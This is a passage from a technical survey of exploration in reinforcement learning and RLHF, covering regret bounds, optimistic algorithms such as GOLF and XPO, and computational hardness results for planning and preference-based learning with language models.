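Wang and colleagues' regret bound, for problems without a KL penalty, is of order √(d_E² H² T log N · log M), where d_E is the eluder dimension, T is the number of steps rather than episodes, and M is the number of representatives needed to cover all states and actions. For linear functions this gives √(d⁴H²T), which is √d worse than the bound for LSVI-UCB. They describe the algorithm as efficient "both computationally and statistically", but acknowledge that its computational efficiency depends on being able to solve the regression, solve a constrained optimisation for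 the width, and test whether past data determine the value at a new point. They give a closed form for the width only in the linear case.

Zhao and colleagues add the KL penalty. Their algorithm KL-LSVI-UCB replaces the maximum over actions with the log-partition value, and its regret is of order

η H² d log(N′TH/δ),

where d now sums the eluder dimensions of the H steps and optimal values lie between 0 and 1. N′ multiplies the number of value functions at one step, the number at the next step, and the number of possible bonuses there. If the logarithm of the number of bonuses grows with T, the regret bound is no longer logarithmic. Zhao and colleagues assume a finite class of bonuses and refer to earlier work for ways to compute them approximately.

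The proof replaces the optimal policy with the learner's policy one step at a time. Each replacement is a single-step problem in which the optimal Q-function is the reward, so the squared-error argument applies. The error in Q at one step is at most the expected sum of the regression errors from that step to the end of the episode. One factor of H comes from squaring this sum of up to H terms, and the other comes from adding up the H replacements.

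As printed, their completeness assumption covers only backups of functions in the class, while the algorithm backs up f̂ plus a bonus. Hong and colleagues instead require the class to contain a function within ζ of the backup of each optimistic Q-function the algorithm produces. Their regret bound, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, is of order η(H²d + H³Tζ²) up to logarithms. For H = 5 and λ = 5, the last term adds 25ζ² per episode, so ζ = 0.06 keeps it below 0.1. If a factor of d = 40 is missing here as well, ζ has to be 0.01. This condition is hard to check in advance because the functions it refers to depend on the data.

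### Optimism at the first step only

A learner can avoid bonuses by keeping a set of candidate Q-functions and ruling them out as data arrive. In each episode, it picks the remaining candidate with the highest value at the start state and follows the policy derived from it. If the true Q-function is still in the set, the chosen candidate's value is at least the optimal value. The policy either achieves that value or produces evidence against the candidate.

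OLIVE, the algorithm in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), tests each candidate Q-function f by its average Bellman error, which is the average difference between f's value at one step and the reward plus f's value at the next state. Along the trajectories of f's policy, these errors add up to the predicted return minus the actual return. If the prediction is too high, at least one step has a positive average error. The learner collects more data at that step and discards every candidate with a large average error there. The true Q-function has an average error of zero, so the learner keeps it.

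The Bellman rank M limits how often this can happen. It is the smallest M for which one can write the average error of any hypothesis g, on states reached by the policy of any hypothesis f, as an inner product of two M-dimensional vectors, one for f and one for g. A surviving hypothesis is nearly orthogonal to the vectors of all earlier policies at that step. If it fails in turn, its policy's vector must point in a new direction, and M dimensions have room for only so many. OLIVE needs on the order of

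M²H³K log(N/δ) / ε²

episodes, where K is the number of actions and a further logarithm depends on the size of the vectors. It needs the class to contain a valid function, but not completeness. The factor K makes the bound useless when an action is a whole response.

*Bilinear Classes* (2021) extends this idea to models with other inner-product structures and other tests of a hypothesis. Its examples include linear MDPs, linear Bellman-complete models, linear mixtures of known transition models, and models whose optimal Q-function and optimal value function are both linear. The learner still has to find the most optimistic hypothesis that passes all the tests.

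GOLF, from *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021), uses squared errors instead of averages. Its name stands for "global optimism based on local fitting". For each step h, let L_h(g, f) be the sum over past data of

( g(s, a) − reward − max over a′ of f(next state, a′) )².

A small L_h(f_h, f_{h+1}) would suggest that f is consistent with the data, but random transitions make it large even for the true Q-function. GOLF therefore compares it with the best fit to the same targets. In each episode the learner solves

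maximise the value of f₁ at the start state,
subject to L_h(f_h, f_{h+1}) ≤ min over g of L_h(g, f_{h+1}) + β for every h.

The comparison works if the functions g include the backup of f_{h+1}. Since f_{h+1} has no bonus, ordinary completeness is enough. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* proves that GOLF's complexity measure is small for every complete class with a small eluder dimension, and also for some problems where neither the eluder dimension nor the Bellman rank is small.

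These algorithms need weaker assumptions about the class but are harder to compute. In GOLF, checking one hypothesis takes a regression at every step, and the learner has to find the best hypothesis that passes. A regression oracle fits functions to given targets, but here the targets change with the hypothesis. OLIVE's search is NP-hard even in finite models.

Zhao and colleagues' fast rate doesn't directly apply to these methods either. The proof requires an overestimate of the optimal Q-function for every state and action, but these methods guarantee an overestimate only of the value at the start. XPO, which adds first-step optimism to a language model's training loss, has a bound of order 1/ε².

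### Sampling from the Gibbs policy

Even with an exact bonus, the learner has to sample from the Gibbs policy of the optimistic reward, and KL-UCB relies on an oracle for this step. As in the offline case, rejection sampling can take e^(1/λ) draws per response, or about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, if the optimistic reward never exceeds 1. Zhao and colleagues don't clip the optimistic reward, so it can reach 2, and the worst case at the same λ rises to e^20, or about 490 million draws. Clipping it at 1, as Hong and colleagues do, doesn't weaken the statistical guarantees, because the true reward never exceeds 1.

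Each draw also needs its own bonus. Computing the bonuses for 22,000 draws by searching all pairs of 2^20 candidates takes about 1.2 × 10^16 comparisons, or 140 days at a billion per second. Using the width of a confidence set instead reduces this to 23 seconds, but only because the class is so small.

For long responses, Wu and colleagues propose sampling one token at a time, as language models normally do. But under the Gibbs policy, the exact probability of the next token depends on the log-partition value of everything that could follow it, so each token still requires a sum over all possible continuations. A practical system would approximate that value with a trained network, or run PPO on the reward plus the bonus. The regret proof assumes exact computation, which neither method provides.

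### A second policy that seeks uncertainty

With preference feedback, the learner chooses two responses per prompt, and only one needs to be good. Xiong and colleagues take the first response from a main policy π¹, the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward without a bonus. They take the second from a policy called the enhancer, chosen to make the comparison informative.

They assume linear rewards. A comparison reveals only a difference in reward, so the matrix Σ adds up outer products of feature differences, plus a ridge term. Let φ(π) be the average feature vector of a policy π, and define

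Γ(π) = β √( (φ(π) − φ(π¹))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π¹)) ).

With high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference between π and π¹ is at most Γ(π). Combining this with the Gibbs identity gives

J(π) − J(π¹) ≤ Γ(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π¹).

For the optimal policy, the left side is at least zero, so λ · KL(π ‖ π¹) is at most Γ(π). The learner searches only among policies that satisfy this inequality and picks the one with the largest Γ as the enhancer. Since the optimal policy is among them, the shortfall of π¹ is at most the enhancer's Γ. If no policy in the set has a large uncertainty Γ, π¹ is nearly optimal. Otherwise, comparing π¹ with the enhancer provides information in a direction that the data cover poorly.

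With a linear model, the learner's uncertainty can be large only a limited number of times. For example, with 25 features, a ridge term of 1 and feature differences of length at most 1, the uncertainty before multiplying by β can exceed 0.1 at most about 35,000 times. Zhao and colleagues give the number of samples as order d²/ε², omitting the factor that comes from preference learning.

Finding the enhancer is difficult even for linear rewards. It requires maximising Γ, a convex function of the policy, which is in general a non-convex problem. Γ also appears in the constraint, and computing φ(π) requires averaging over all responses. Xiong and colleagues therefore use variants of the main policy in practice. Under their theory, the second response can come from the reference policy if existing data cover both the optimal policy and the reference policy well.

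Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2024 method by Hoang Tran as a reasonable approximation. It samples four responses from the current model, ranks them with a small preference model of 0.4 billion parameters, and compares the best with the worst. The model trained this way reached the top of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for chat models, but we can't tell from a leaderboard score whether the improvement came from better exploration or from fresh data.

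Choosing the best and worst of four makes the two responses different, but it doesn't account for which differences the learner has already seen. The reward model may already predict the outcome well for a pair with a large estimated gap. The method also rarely selects responses that the current model is very unlikely to produce, since taking the best of four raises a response's probability at most fourfold, for example from one in a million to four in a million.

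### Cheaper bonuses

The simplest bonus for a neural network comes from an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models with different random seeds or on different subsets of the data, and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average reward. This replaces the search over all pairs in the class with a comparison of a few pairs, such as 28 for eight models. If training drives all eight towards the same mistake on unfamiliar responses, they agree there and the bonus vanishes. The confidence bound then no longer holds, because the true reward may lie outside the ensemble's range. A larger multiplier helps only where the models disagree.

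A second approximation treats the last hidden layer of the reward model as fixed features and computes the elliptical bonus from them. With 4,096 features, this takes about 17 million multiplications per response, far fewer than running the network. The bonus is exact for the linear model on top of those features, so the guarantee fails only to the extent that the true reward isn't linear in them. The learner can't distinguish two responses with the same features, even if people would rate them differently.

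The misspecification result applies to this case if the features stay frozen. At λ = 0.1, the printed bound puts the unavoidable loss near 0.1 when ζ = 0.1. With the factor of d = 4,096 restored, ζ has to be about 0.0016 to keep the loss at that level, which is hard to expect of a reward model trained on human judgements. If the developer keeps training the network, the features change, and the developer has to recompute the matrix Λ from all past responses. The old confidence intervals no longer apply, because the proof assumes a fixed class.

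Both methods need a multiplier, which developers tune in practice. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for preferences with β² = 4e log(NT/δ), which gives β ≈ 18 for 2^20 candidates, a million rounds and δ = 0.05. Their experiments use the elliptical bonus with β = 0.1, for linear rewards with 25 features and ten possible responses. With a multiplier this small, the bonus no longer covers the error that the proof allows for, so it is a heuristic.

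Sampling without any bonus was competitive in the same experiments. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the regularised policy, which explores somewhat on its own. With only ten responses, such a policy soon tries all of them unless the reference policy is very uneven. The experiments therefore don't test the case discussed in the first section, where the reference policy almost never produces the better response and exploration matters most.

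## Hardness results and which of them apply to language models

Nobody knows an efficient method for several of the computations in the previous section, such as the search for the most optimistic hypothesis, but someone may still find one. A hardness result is stronger evidence that no efficient method exists, because it shows that such a method would also efficiently solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve efficiently despite decades of effort. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, each of the form "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for 3-SAT. Most computer scientists believe that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

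Some hardness results concern a step in one algorithm that another algorithm may avoid. Others concern the learning problem itself, so they apply to every algorithm.

### OLIVE's search

OLIVE keeps the hypotheses whose average Bellman errors are zero on past data and follows the most optimistic one. *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding this hypothesis is NP-hard even in tabular models, where a hypothesis is a table of values g(x) and a table of actions π(x). The proof assumes exact averages and zero tolerance, so the hardness is not caused by sampling noise.

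The difficulty appears in a simplified case where the values are fixed, so each state contributes an error that depends only on the action chosen there. If one action contributes +w and the other −w, with a different w for each state, the learner must choose the signs so that the errors sum to zero. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. The learner can't choose the actions one state at a time, because errors in different states can cancel. Dann and colleagues prove hardness when the values are also free, and they name the joint search over values and policies as one cause.

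They also consider three oracles: least-squares regression, linear programming over value functions, and cost-sensitive classification, which finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of examples. All three run in polynomial time on tabular models. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls to them, it would also run in polynomial time on tabular models, which is impossible unless P = NP.

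Tabular models are easy to learn, since planners such as UCBVI-Ent+ need only a backward pass over a table. The theorem therefore shows a weakness of OLIVE and leaves open whether another algorithm could match OLIVE's sample bound efficiently, as Dann and colleagues acknowledge.

### Linear optimal values

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves a hardness result for learning in models with deterministic transitions, two actions per state, and optimal value functions V* and Q* that are linear in d known features. The learner can query any state for the next state, the features and a noisy reward, and must find a policy within 1/4 of the optimal return. The analysis in *Bilinear Classes* shows that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough. But Kane and colleagues show that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find such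 a policy in time polynomial in d with an error probability of 1/10. NP ≠ RP means, roughly, that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The reduction starts from a formula with v variables and at most one satisfying assignment w*. Each state of the model is an assignment. The learner sees a clause that the current assignment violates and flips one of its three variables. Since w* satisfies that clause, at least one of the flips brings the assignment closer to w*. Reaching w* earns a large reward. If the learner runs out of steps, it gets a reward with a tiny probability that depends on its distance from w*. Finding a good policy therefore amounts to finding w*. (A small tree of binary choices replaces the three actions with two.)

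If true is written as +1 and false as −1, the distance from an assignment w of v variables to w* is (v − w·w*)/2. Kane and colleagues make the expected reward a low-degree polynomial in this distance, and the optimal value is one too. A polynomial of degree p in w·w* is a weighted sum of products of up to p entries of w, so the values are linear, with these products as features and weights that encode w*. For 100 variables and degree 2, there are 5,051 features.

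A learner with unlimited computing power could infer the formula from the transitions and try all 2^v assignments, so it would hardly need any rewards. An efficient learner can't try every assignment, and the rewards don't help it because the reward at the end of an episode is almost always zero.

The hardness result depends on noisy rewards. If rewards were deterministic, the learner would see each tiny expected reward exactly and could use it as a linear equation for the weights. An earlier algorithm solves the deterministic version in time of order dH, according to *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023).

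The 2023 paper also strengthens the lower bound. It assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which states that, for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm decides 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). Under this assumption, no algorithm can find a policy within 1/8 of the optimum with probability 9/10 in time exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, when there are three actions. The best known algorithms take time of about exp(min(d, √H)). If the number of features may grow as fast as H^(log H), the lower bound rises to about exp(√H), which nearly matches the running time of these algorithms.

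The earlier construction gave only a quasi-polynomial bound, because a learner begins to observe the small reward after quasi-polynomially many episodes. An exponentially small reward would fix this, but an exponential function of the distance isn't a low-degree polynomial. Kane and colleagues therefore divide the episode into rounds and multiply the reward by one low-degree polynomial per round. The learner must flip some variables in every round, so the product shrinks exponentially. The factors from past rounds are known numbers, so the value remains linear in a moderate number of features.

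### Easy regression, hard exploration

Fitting a neural network is intractable in the worst case but usually works. A hardness result that relies on regression being hard is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, ask whether exploration can be hard even when regression is comparatively easy.

Some hardness results concern block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states produce rich observations. For example, a robot might see camera images of a few rooms. A decoder maps each observation to its hidden state, and the learner knows only that the decoder belongs to some class Φ. The corresponding regression problem is to predict a label whose average depends only on the hidden state.

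The first theorem concerns reward-free exploration, where the learner must find a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible. For any constant C, there is a family of block MDPs in which this takes at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression, where S counts the hidden states and A the actions. The proof relies on the problem of learning parities with noise, in which a secret string marks some of n positions. Each example consists of n random bits and the parity of the marked bits, which is flipped with probability 1/2 − δ. The proof assumes that the time needed to find the secret string grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

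A two-step version shows the idea. The hidden state is a single bit, and each observation contains the sum of that bit and a parity with noise 1/2 − δ. In regression, the label matches the hidden state with probability 1/2 + ε, so adding the label to the observation leaves a parity with noise 1/2 − 2δε. An exploring learner has no labels and can cancel the state only by combining two observations from the same episode, which leaves noise of 1/2 − 2δ². For δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the noise is 0.498 with labels and 0.4998 without them. The full proof extends this to long episodes, in which random actions rarely reach every state.

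The second theorem covers learning with rewards. It assumes that some pseudorandom permutations (keyed scramblings that look random to anyone without the key) take sub-exponential time to break. Under this assumption, there is a family of block MDPs for which an algorithm with a regression oracle needs either exponential time or an exponentially accurate oracle. In this family, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states. The learner therefore can't construct labels that carry information about those states, so the regression oracle has nothing useful to fit.

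In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) identify two-context regression as an oracle that does suffice. It predicts a label from two observations, such as whether the second followed the first or came from a different episode. Under a mild condition on Φ, an efficient method for two-context regression gives an efficient method for reward-free exploration in block MDPs, and vice versa.

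The reverse direction turns a regression example (x₁, x₂, y) into a two-step episode. The explorer sees x₁ and chooses a number a between 0 and 1, then sees x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)² and a dummy state otherwise. A policy that reaches a given hidden state as often as possible must therefore guess y well whenever x₂ belongs to that state. The explorer returns such a policy for every hidden state, and an ordinary regression learns to choose among the policies' guesses based on x₂.

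### Choosing two policies to compare

Preference feedback adds another difficulty. Xiong and colleagues pair the main policy with an enhancer, a policy chosen to make the reward difference between the two as uncertain as possible. A learner can also choose both policies together to maximise this uncertainty. Up to the factor β, the uncertainty Γ is the Σ⁻¹-weighted length of φ(π) − φ(π′), where φ is a policy's average feature vector and Σ summarises past comparisons.

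*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. In a tabular model with known transitions, the possible frequencies form a polytope. Ordinary planning maximises a linear function over this polytope, which is easy. The uncertainty is a norm of a linear function of the frequencies, so it is convex. A convex function over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, but other corners can be local maxima.

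Suppose an episode has two steps, with one state and two actions at each. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that policy π takes the first action at steps 1 and 2, let φ(π) = (p₁, p₂), and let Σ be the identity. The comparison policy π′ takes the first action with probability 0.4 at both steps, so the squared uncertainty is (p₁ − 0.4)² + (p₂ − 0.4)².

| p₁, p₂ | Squared uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.72 |
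| 1, 0 | 0.52 |
| 0, 1 | 0.52 |
| 0, 0 | 0.32 |

All four corners are local maxima, since any small move away from them lowers the value. Gradient ascent from (0.3, 0.3) ends at (0, 0), where the value is less than half the maximum. This example is still easy because the learner can optimise each step separately, which it can't do when past comparisons link the steps. H steps then give 2^H corners.

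Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call the problem intractable and cite *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), by Efroni and colleagues. That paper derives a similar bonus for learning from total rewards and notes that maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general. That general result alone doesn't prove that the specific functions in these bonuses are hard to maximise.

A short reduction from maximum cut shows that finding the most uncertain policy exactly is hard. Maximum cut is the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. In the reduction, each vertex gets one step of the episode, with two actions that set that step's feature to +1 or −1, and π′ chooses uniformly. The past data contain many comparisons that vary a single step, plus one comparison for each edge. Each edge's comparison pairs two trajectories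 that differ at both its endpoints, +1 at both in one and −1 at both in the other. This makes the learner slightly more certain about a policy that gives the endpoints equal signs. With enough single-step comparisons, the most uncertain policy gives opposite signs to the endpoints of as many edges as possible, which is a maximum cut. As with OLIVE, this shows that one computation is hard for some data, and an algorithm that collects its own data might never encounter such a case.

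A learner that only explores doesn't need the exact maximum. The squared uncertainty is a sum of d terms, one for each eigenvector of Σ, so the largest term is at least 1/d of the total. For each eigenvector, the learner can solve two ordinary planning problems to find the policies with the highest and lowest average feature value in that direction. The best of the d resulting pairs has at least 1/√d of the maximum uncertainty. For d = 25, this means 50 planning problems and a loss of at most a factor of 5. Since the number of samples scales with the inverse square of the accuracy, the learner may need 25 times as many samples. So the bonus alone doesn't prevent polynomial running time when planning is easy.

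A KL penalty doesn't fix the exact version. In the two-step example, the squared uncertainty minus λ times the KL divergence from π′ is concave for λ ≥ 1/2, so only one maximum remains. That maximum is at π′, so the learner compares π′ with itself and learns nothing.

### Efficient algorithms beyond linear MDPs

Some model classes larger than linear MDPs allow efficient learning, such as linear Bellman-complete models. These satisfy only ordinary completeness for linear functions, which is not enough for the elliptical bonuses of LSVI-UCB, but Golowich and Moitra gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2024 for any constant number of actions. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* covers the deterministic case.

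The hard models of Kane and colleagues also have deterministic transitions and linear optimal values, so completeness accounts for the difference. Completeness requires the backup of every linear function to be linear, including functions far from optimal. In text generation, this would mean that for any weights, the best score available after adding a token is linear in the features before that choice. There is no obvious reason for a language model's features to have this property.

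For block MDPs whose hidden states change deterministically, Dann and colleagues give an algorithm called VALOR. It explores sequences of actions as a tree and stores a value estimate for each hidden state it finds. At a new node, it computes the highest and lowest values consistent with the stored estimates. If the two are close, it doesn't explore that branch further. It makes polynomially many oracle calls and only requires the classes to contain the optimal value function and policy. With M hidden states per step and K actions, VALOR needs on the order of M³H⁸K/ε⁵ trajectories, times logarithms of the class sizes.

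When hidden states change randomly, Rohatgi and Foster use two-context regression to estimate how likely each observation is to follow another. Their algorithm then rewards policies for reaching observations that have similar predecessors, since these probably share a hidden state. It returns at most H²S² policies that together cover the hidden states. The number of episodes is polynomial, but the formula for the required regression accuracy has exponents in the dozens, so the algorithm is far from practical.

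The same paper shows that ordinary regression is enough if the learner can reset to any observation it has already seen. The learner draws many successors of the same observation and trains a predictor to identify which observation a given successor came from. Golowich and colleagues show that ordinary regression isn't enough without resets, so resets save computation.

Block MDPs are a special case of low-rank MDPs, which are linear MDPs with unknown features. Oracle-efficient algorithms exist for low-rank MDPs too, but they appear to need more complex oracles. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the analogue of ordinary regression is not enough for low-rank MDPs, even with resets.

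None of the algorithms in this part has a guarantee for the KL-regularised objective or for preferences. Reward-free exploration makes both extensions plausible in block MDPs. The learner could first find the covering policies, then use their trajectories to collect preferences and fit a reward, and then plan backwards with the log-partition value. If the reward depends only on the hidden state and action, so does the expected regularised value of the next observation, even when the reference policy depends on the whole observation. Each backward step is therefore still an ordinary regression. The extension is less direct for linear Bellman-complete models, because the class would have to be closed under the log-partition backup instead of the maximum.

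### What carries over to text generation

When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are known exactly and generation can restart from any prefix. Hardness results that depend on unknown transitions therefore don't apply, but the hardness that comes from planning remains.

| Result | Source of the difficulty | Single text response |
|---|---|---|
| Dann and colleagues, OLIVE | Form of the optimistic search | Avoidable with another algorithm |
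| Kane and colleagues, linear values | Planning with noisy rewards | Applies when λ is small |
| Golowich and colleagues, block MDPs | Hidden states and unknown dynamics | Does not apply |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, policy pairs | Convex maximisation | Applies to the exact bonus |

Planning can be hard even when the reward function is known. Suppose the prompt contains a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, the response is 100 binary tokens that assign values to them, and the reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to compute, but finding the best response means solving 3-SAT. An efficient planner for every easily computed reward function would therefore imply P = NP, or NP = RP if the planner is randomised.

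Kane and colleagues show that the problem remains hard when rewards are noisy, even if the optimal values are linear. One can write their model as text by letting each token stand for an action and computing the features from the assignment that the tokens so far produce. The transitions are then those of ordinary text generation, and the optimal values are still linear.

The theorem concerns the plain return, but it also limits algorithms that maximise J when λ is small enough. With a uniform reference policy over two tokens, the KL penalty of any policy is at most λH log 2, which is just under 1/8 for H = 100 and λ = 0.0018. A policy whose J is within 1/8 of the best therefore has a return within 1/4 of the best, so finding one is as hard as the original problem. This argument doesn't cover algorithms that assume the regularised values, rather than the plain ones, are exactly linear.

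The problem can become easy at larger λ. In the 3-SAT example, the uniform reference policy finds the single satisfying assignment with probability 2^(−100). At λ = 0.1, the best J is about 10^(−27), so the reference policy is already practically optimal. At λ = 0.01, the best J is 0.31, and a near-optimal policy must find the satisfying assignment often. The change happens near λ = 1/(100 log 2) ≈ 0.014. A reference policy that finds good responses more often also makes the search easier, and its coverage gives a separate lower bound on running time.

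Rewards are noisy at some stages of RLHF and deterministic at others. Human labels are noisy, so the result of Kane and colleagues can apply to learning from them. A fitted reward model always returns the same number for a given prompt and response, so the efficient algorithm for deterministic rewards could plan against it if the optimal values were linear and the number of actions were small. The reward in the 3-SAT example is also deterministic, but planning is hard there because the optimal values aren't linear in a small set of known features.

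The cryptographic results don't apply to a single response, since the environment adds no observations after the prompt. Golowich and colleagues point out that exploration reduces to regression in block MDPs with one step and in those with deterministic dynamics, but neither reduction is useful for text. The one-step reduction relies on random actions to cover every response, which is infeasible with 10^470 possible responses. The deterministic reduction is polynomial in the number of hidden states, which is far too large if every prefix of a text counts as its own state. VALOR is also impractical, because even with only one hidden state per step, its bound for 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.1 is about 5 × 10²⁵ trajectories.

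The maximum-cut reduction for policy pairs uses known transitions and binary tokens, so it applies to text without changes. But a developer can avoid the maximisation by sampling a few responses to each prompt and comparing the pair whose difference is most uncertain. Like the best-and-worst-of-four method, this rarely selects responses that the current policy is very unlikely to produce.

The dynamics are again unknown when a model holds a conversation or uses software tools, because it can't predict the replies. The user's intentions or the state of a program then act as hidden states, and exploration could be harder than regression. But if a developer trains the model against a simulated user or a saved program state, the learner can return to earlier points. Ordinary regression is then enough, by Rohatgi and Foster's reset result, when the environment is close to a block MDP with few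 hidden states and few actions.

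## Putting optimism into the training loss

An explicit bonus requires a separate calculation for every response, and nobody knows how to do it exactly for neural networks. A learner can avoid this calculation by fitting the reward optimistically. Among the many reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, it picks one under which some policy could achieve a high value. GOLF does this by searching under constraints, while Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, adds one term to a loss that gradient descent can reduce.

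### From the Gibbs policy to DPO

XPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. For a reward r, the optimal policy is π(y) = π₀(y) exp((r(y) − V)/λ), where V = λ log Z is the best attainable value for the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + V.

Every policy therefore implies a reward function, up to the constant V. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so V cancels and the learner never has to compute Z. If y⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ the rejected one, DPO minimises

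−Σ log σ( λ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − λ log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) )

over a class Π of policies.

In the first section's example, the worst and best responses have reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and Gibbs probabilities 0.28 and 0.34 at λ = 0.5. Their implied rewards are 0.5 · log(0.28/0.6) ≈ −0.38 and 0.5 · log(0.34/0.1) ≈ 0.62. These differ by 1, as do the true rewards.

The DPO loss needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses, which a language model computes directly. One minimisation replaces both reward fitting and planning, and the learner samples from the fitted policy in the ordinary way. But DPO does not encourage exploration, so Online DPO can take exponentially long to find a good response that the reference policy rarely gives.

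### The optimistic term

An obvious way to add optimism is to maximise the log-likelihood of the comparisons plus α times the best attainable value V, for some α > 0. This fails because adding a constant to every reward raises V without changing the likelihood or the resulting policy. One can remove the ambiguity by subtracting the reference policy's average reward. By the formula for r(y), the optimistic term is then

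V − E₀[r(y)] = −λ E₀[log(π(y)/π₀(y))] = λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where E₀ averages over responses from π₀. Since π₀ is fixed, increasing this term means lowering the average of log π(y) over reference responses. XPO therefore minimises

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹᵢ),

where ỹ₁, ỹ₂, … are responses from the reference policy and α now includes the factor λ. In each round the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from π₀, gets a label for the pair, and minimises this loss over all the data so far.

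The first section's two-response problem shows the effect. At λ = 0.01, the reference policy gives response B only about four times in a million, so the first pair almost certainly contains A twice. The label then carries no information, and the DPO loss does not move the policy away from the reference. XPO's extra term penalises probability on A, and nothing in the data offsets it. If the class contains the Gibbs policies for all rewards between 0 and 1, the next policy gives B almost every time. The learner then compares B with A. If people prefer A, the DPO loss grows with every such label until it outweighs the extra term.

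### XPO's theorem

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that total rewards lie between 0 and R, and that Π contains the optimal regularised policy π*. Every policy in Π must also satisfy |log(π(y)/π₀(y))| ≤ V_max/λ for some constant V_max. With a suitable α, the best of the policies from T rounds then falls short of the optimal J by at most order

(V_max + R) e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T )

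with probability at least 1−δ. The right α depends on C, the coverability coefficient, and the learner needs validation data to tell which of its policies is best.

Coverability, C, measures how well a single distribution μ can cover all policies in the class Π. It is the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y) over all policies and responses, for the μ that minimises this largest ratio. For a single prompt, C equals the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives each response. In the two-response problem, C is at most 2, while the ratio of a policy to π₀ can reach about 270,000. XPO's bound can therefore be small even when the reference policy covers good responses badly.

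For language models, C may still be huge. If a network can learn to give any one of a billion responses almost every time, C is close to a billion. The KL weight λ limits C, because a Gibbs policy for rewards between 0 and 1 never gives a response more than e^(1/λ) times its reference probability. This limit is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, but about 10^43 at λ = 0.01. Xie and colleagues also prove the theorem with a more general measure than C, and for linear models that measure is polynomial in the number of features.

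The proof starts from an exact identity. Let e(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y), the error in the reward that π implies, up to a constant. The shortfall of π is

λ E₀[log π(y) − log π*(y)] + E_π[e(y)] − E₀[e(y)].

XPO's extra term keeps the first part small. The other two averages measure the error on a pair with one response from π and one from π₀, which is how the learner chooses its comparisons. The DPO loss controls this error only on pairs from earlier rounds. Coverability limits how often the error can be large on new pairs, because a new policy can only occasionally favour responses that all earlier policies rarely produced.

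The theorem requires deterministic transitions, but the learner doesn't need to know them. With random transitions, the log-ratio of a trajectory no longer equals its reward minus a constant. Suppose there is only one action, after which a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. All policies are then identical and every log-ratio is 0, so DPO predicts that people choose winning and losing trajectories equally often, when they actually prefer the winning one 73 per cent of the time. Single text responses meet the requirement, but conversations with users generally don't.

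### What remains uncomputed

The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimiser of the loss in every round. For single-step policies proportional to exp(φ(y)ᵀθ/λ), with known features φ, the DPO loss is convex in θ because the normalising constants cancel and leave a logistic regression. The extra term contains log π(ỹ) for one response at a time, so its normalising constant doesn't cancel. This adds a concave function of θ to the loss, and the sum can have several local minima.

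Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as λ approaches 0, and they note that the loss becomes convex once λ is at least of order R. The computation is provably easy only in this convex range, where there is little to gain from exploration. At λ = R, for example, the Gibbs policy gives no response more than e times its reference probability.

XPO is still easier to approximate than GOLF because its loss is differentiable and has no constraints, so a developer can run gradient descent on a neural network. But the sample bound doesn't apply to a local minimum. Planning also remains hard. For the 3-SAT prompts of the previous section and a small λ, π* would write satisfying assignments token by token. A class of fast networks is unlikely to contain a policy that does this for every formula, so the theorem's assumption on Π probably fails.

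### VPO and SELM

Two other groups published similar methods in the same week of 2024. VPO (value-incentivized preference optimisation), by Cen and colleagues, subtracts the average reward of a calibration policy that the designer chooses, whereas XPO always uses π₀. VPO also draws both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues report that VPO's guarantee covers only linear rewards in single-step problems, and that its bound grows exponentially with 1/λ.

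Zhang and colleagues gave no sample bound for SELM (self-exploring language models). Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, show that SELM's derivation leads to the same extra term as XPO's. They also point out that VPO's derivation assumes a calibration policy with an average reward of zero, but its implementation uses rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero.

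### When the bonus cancels

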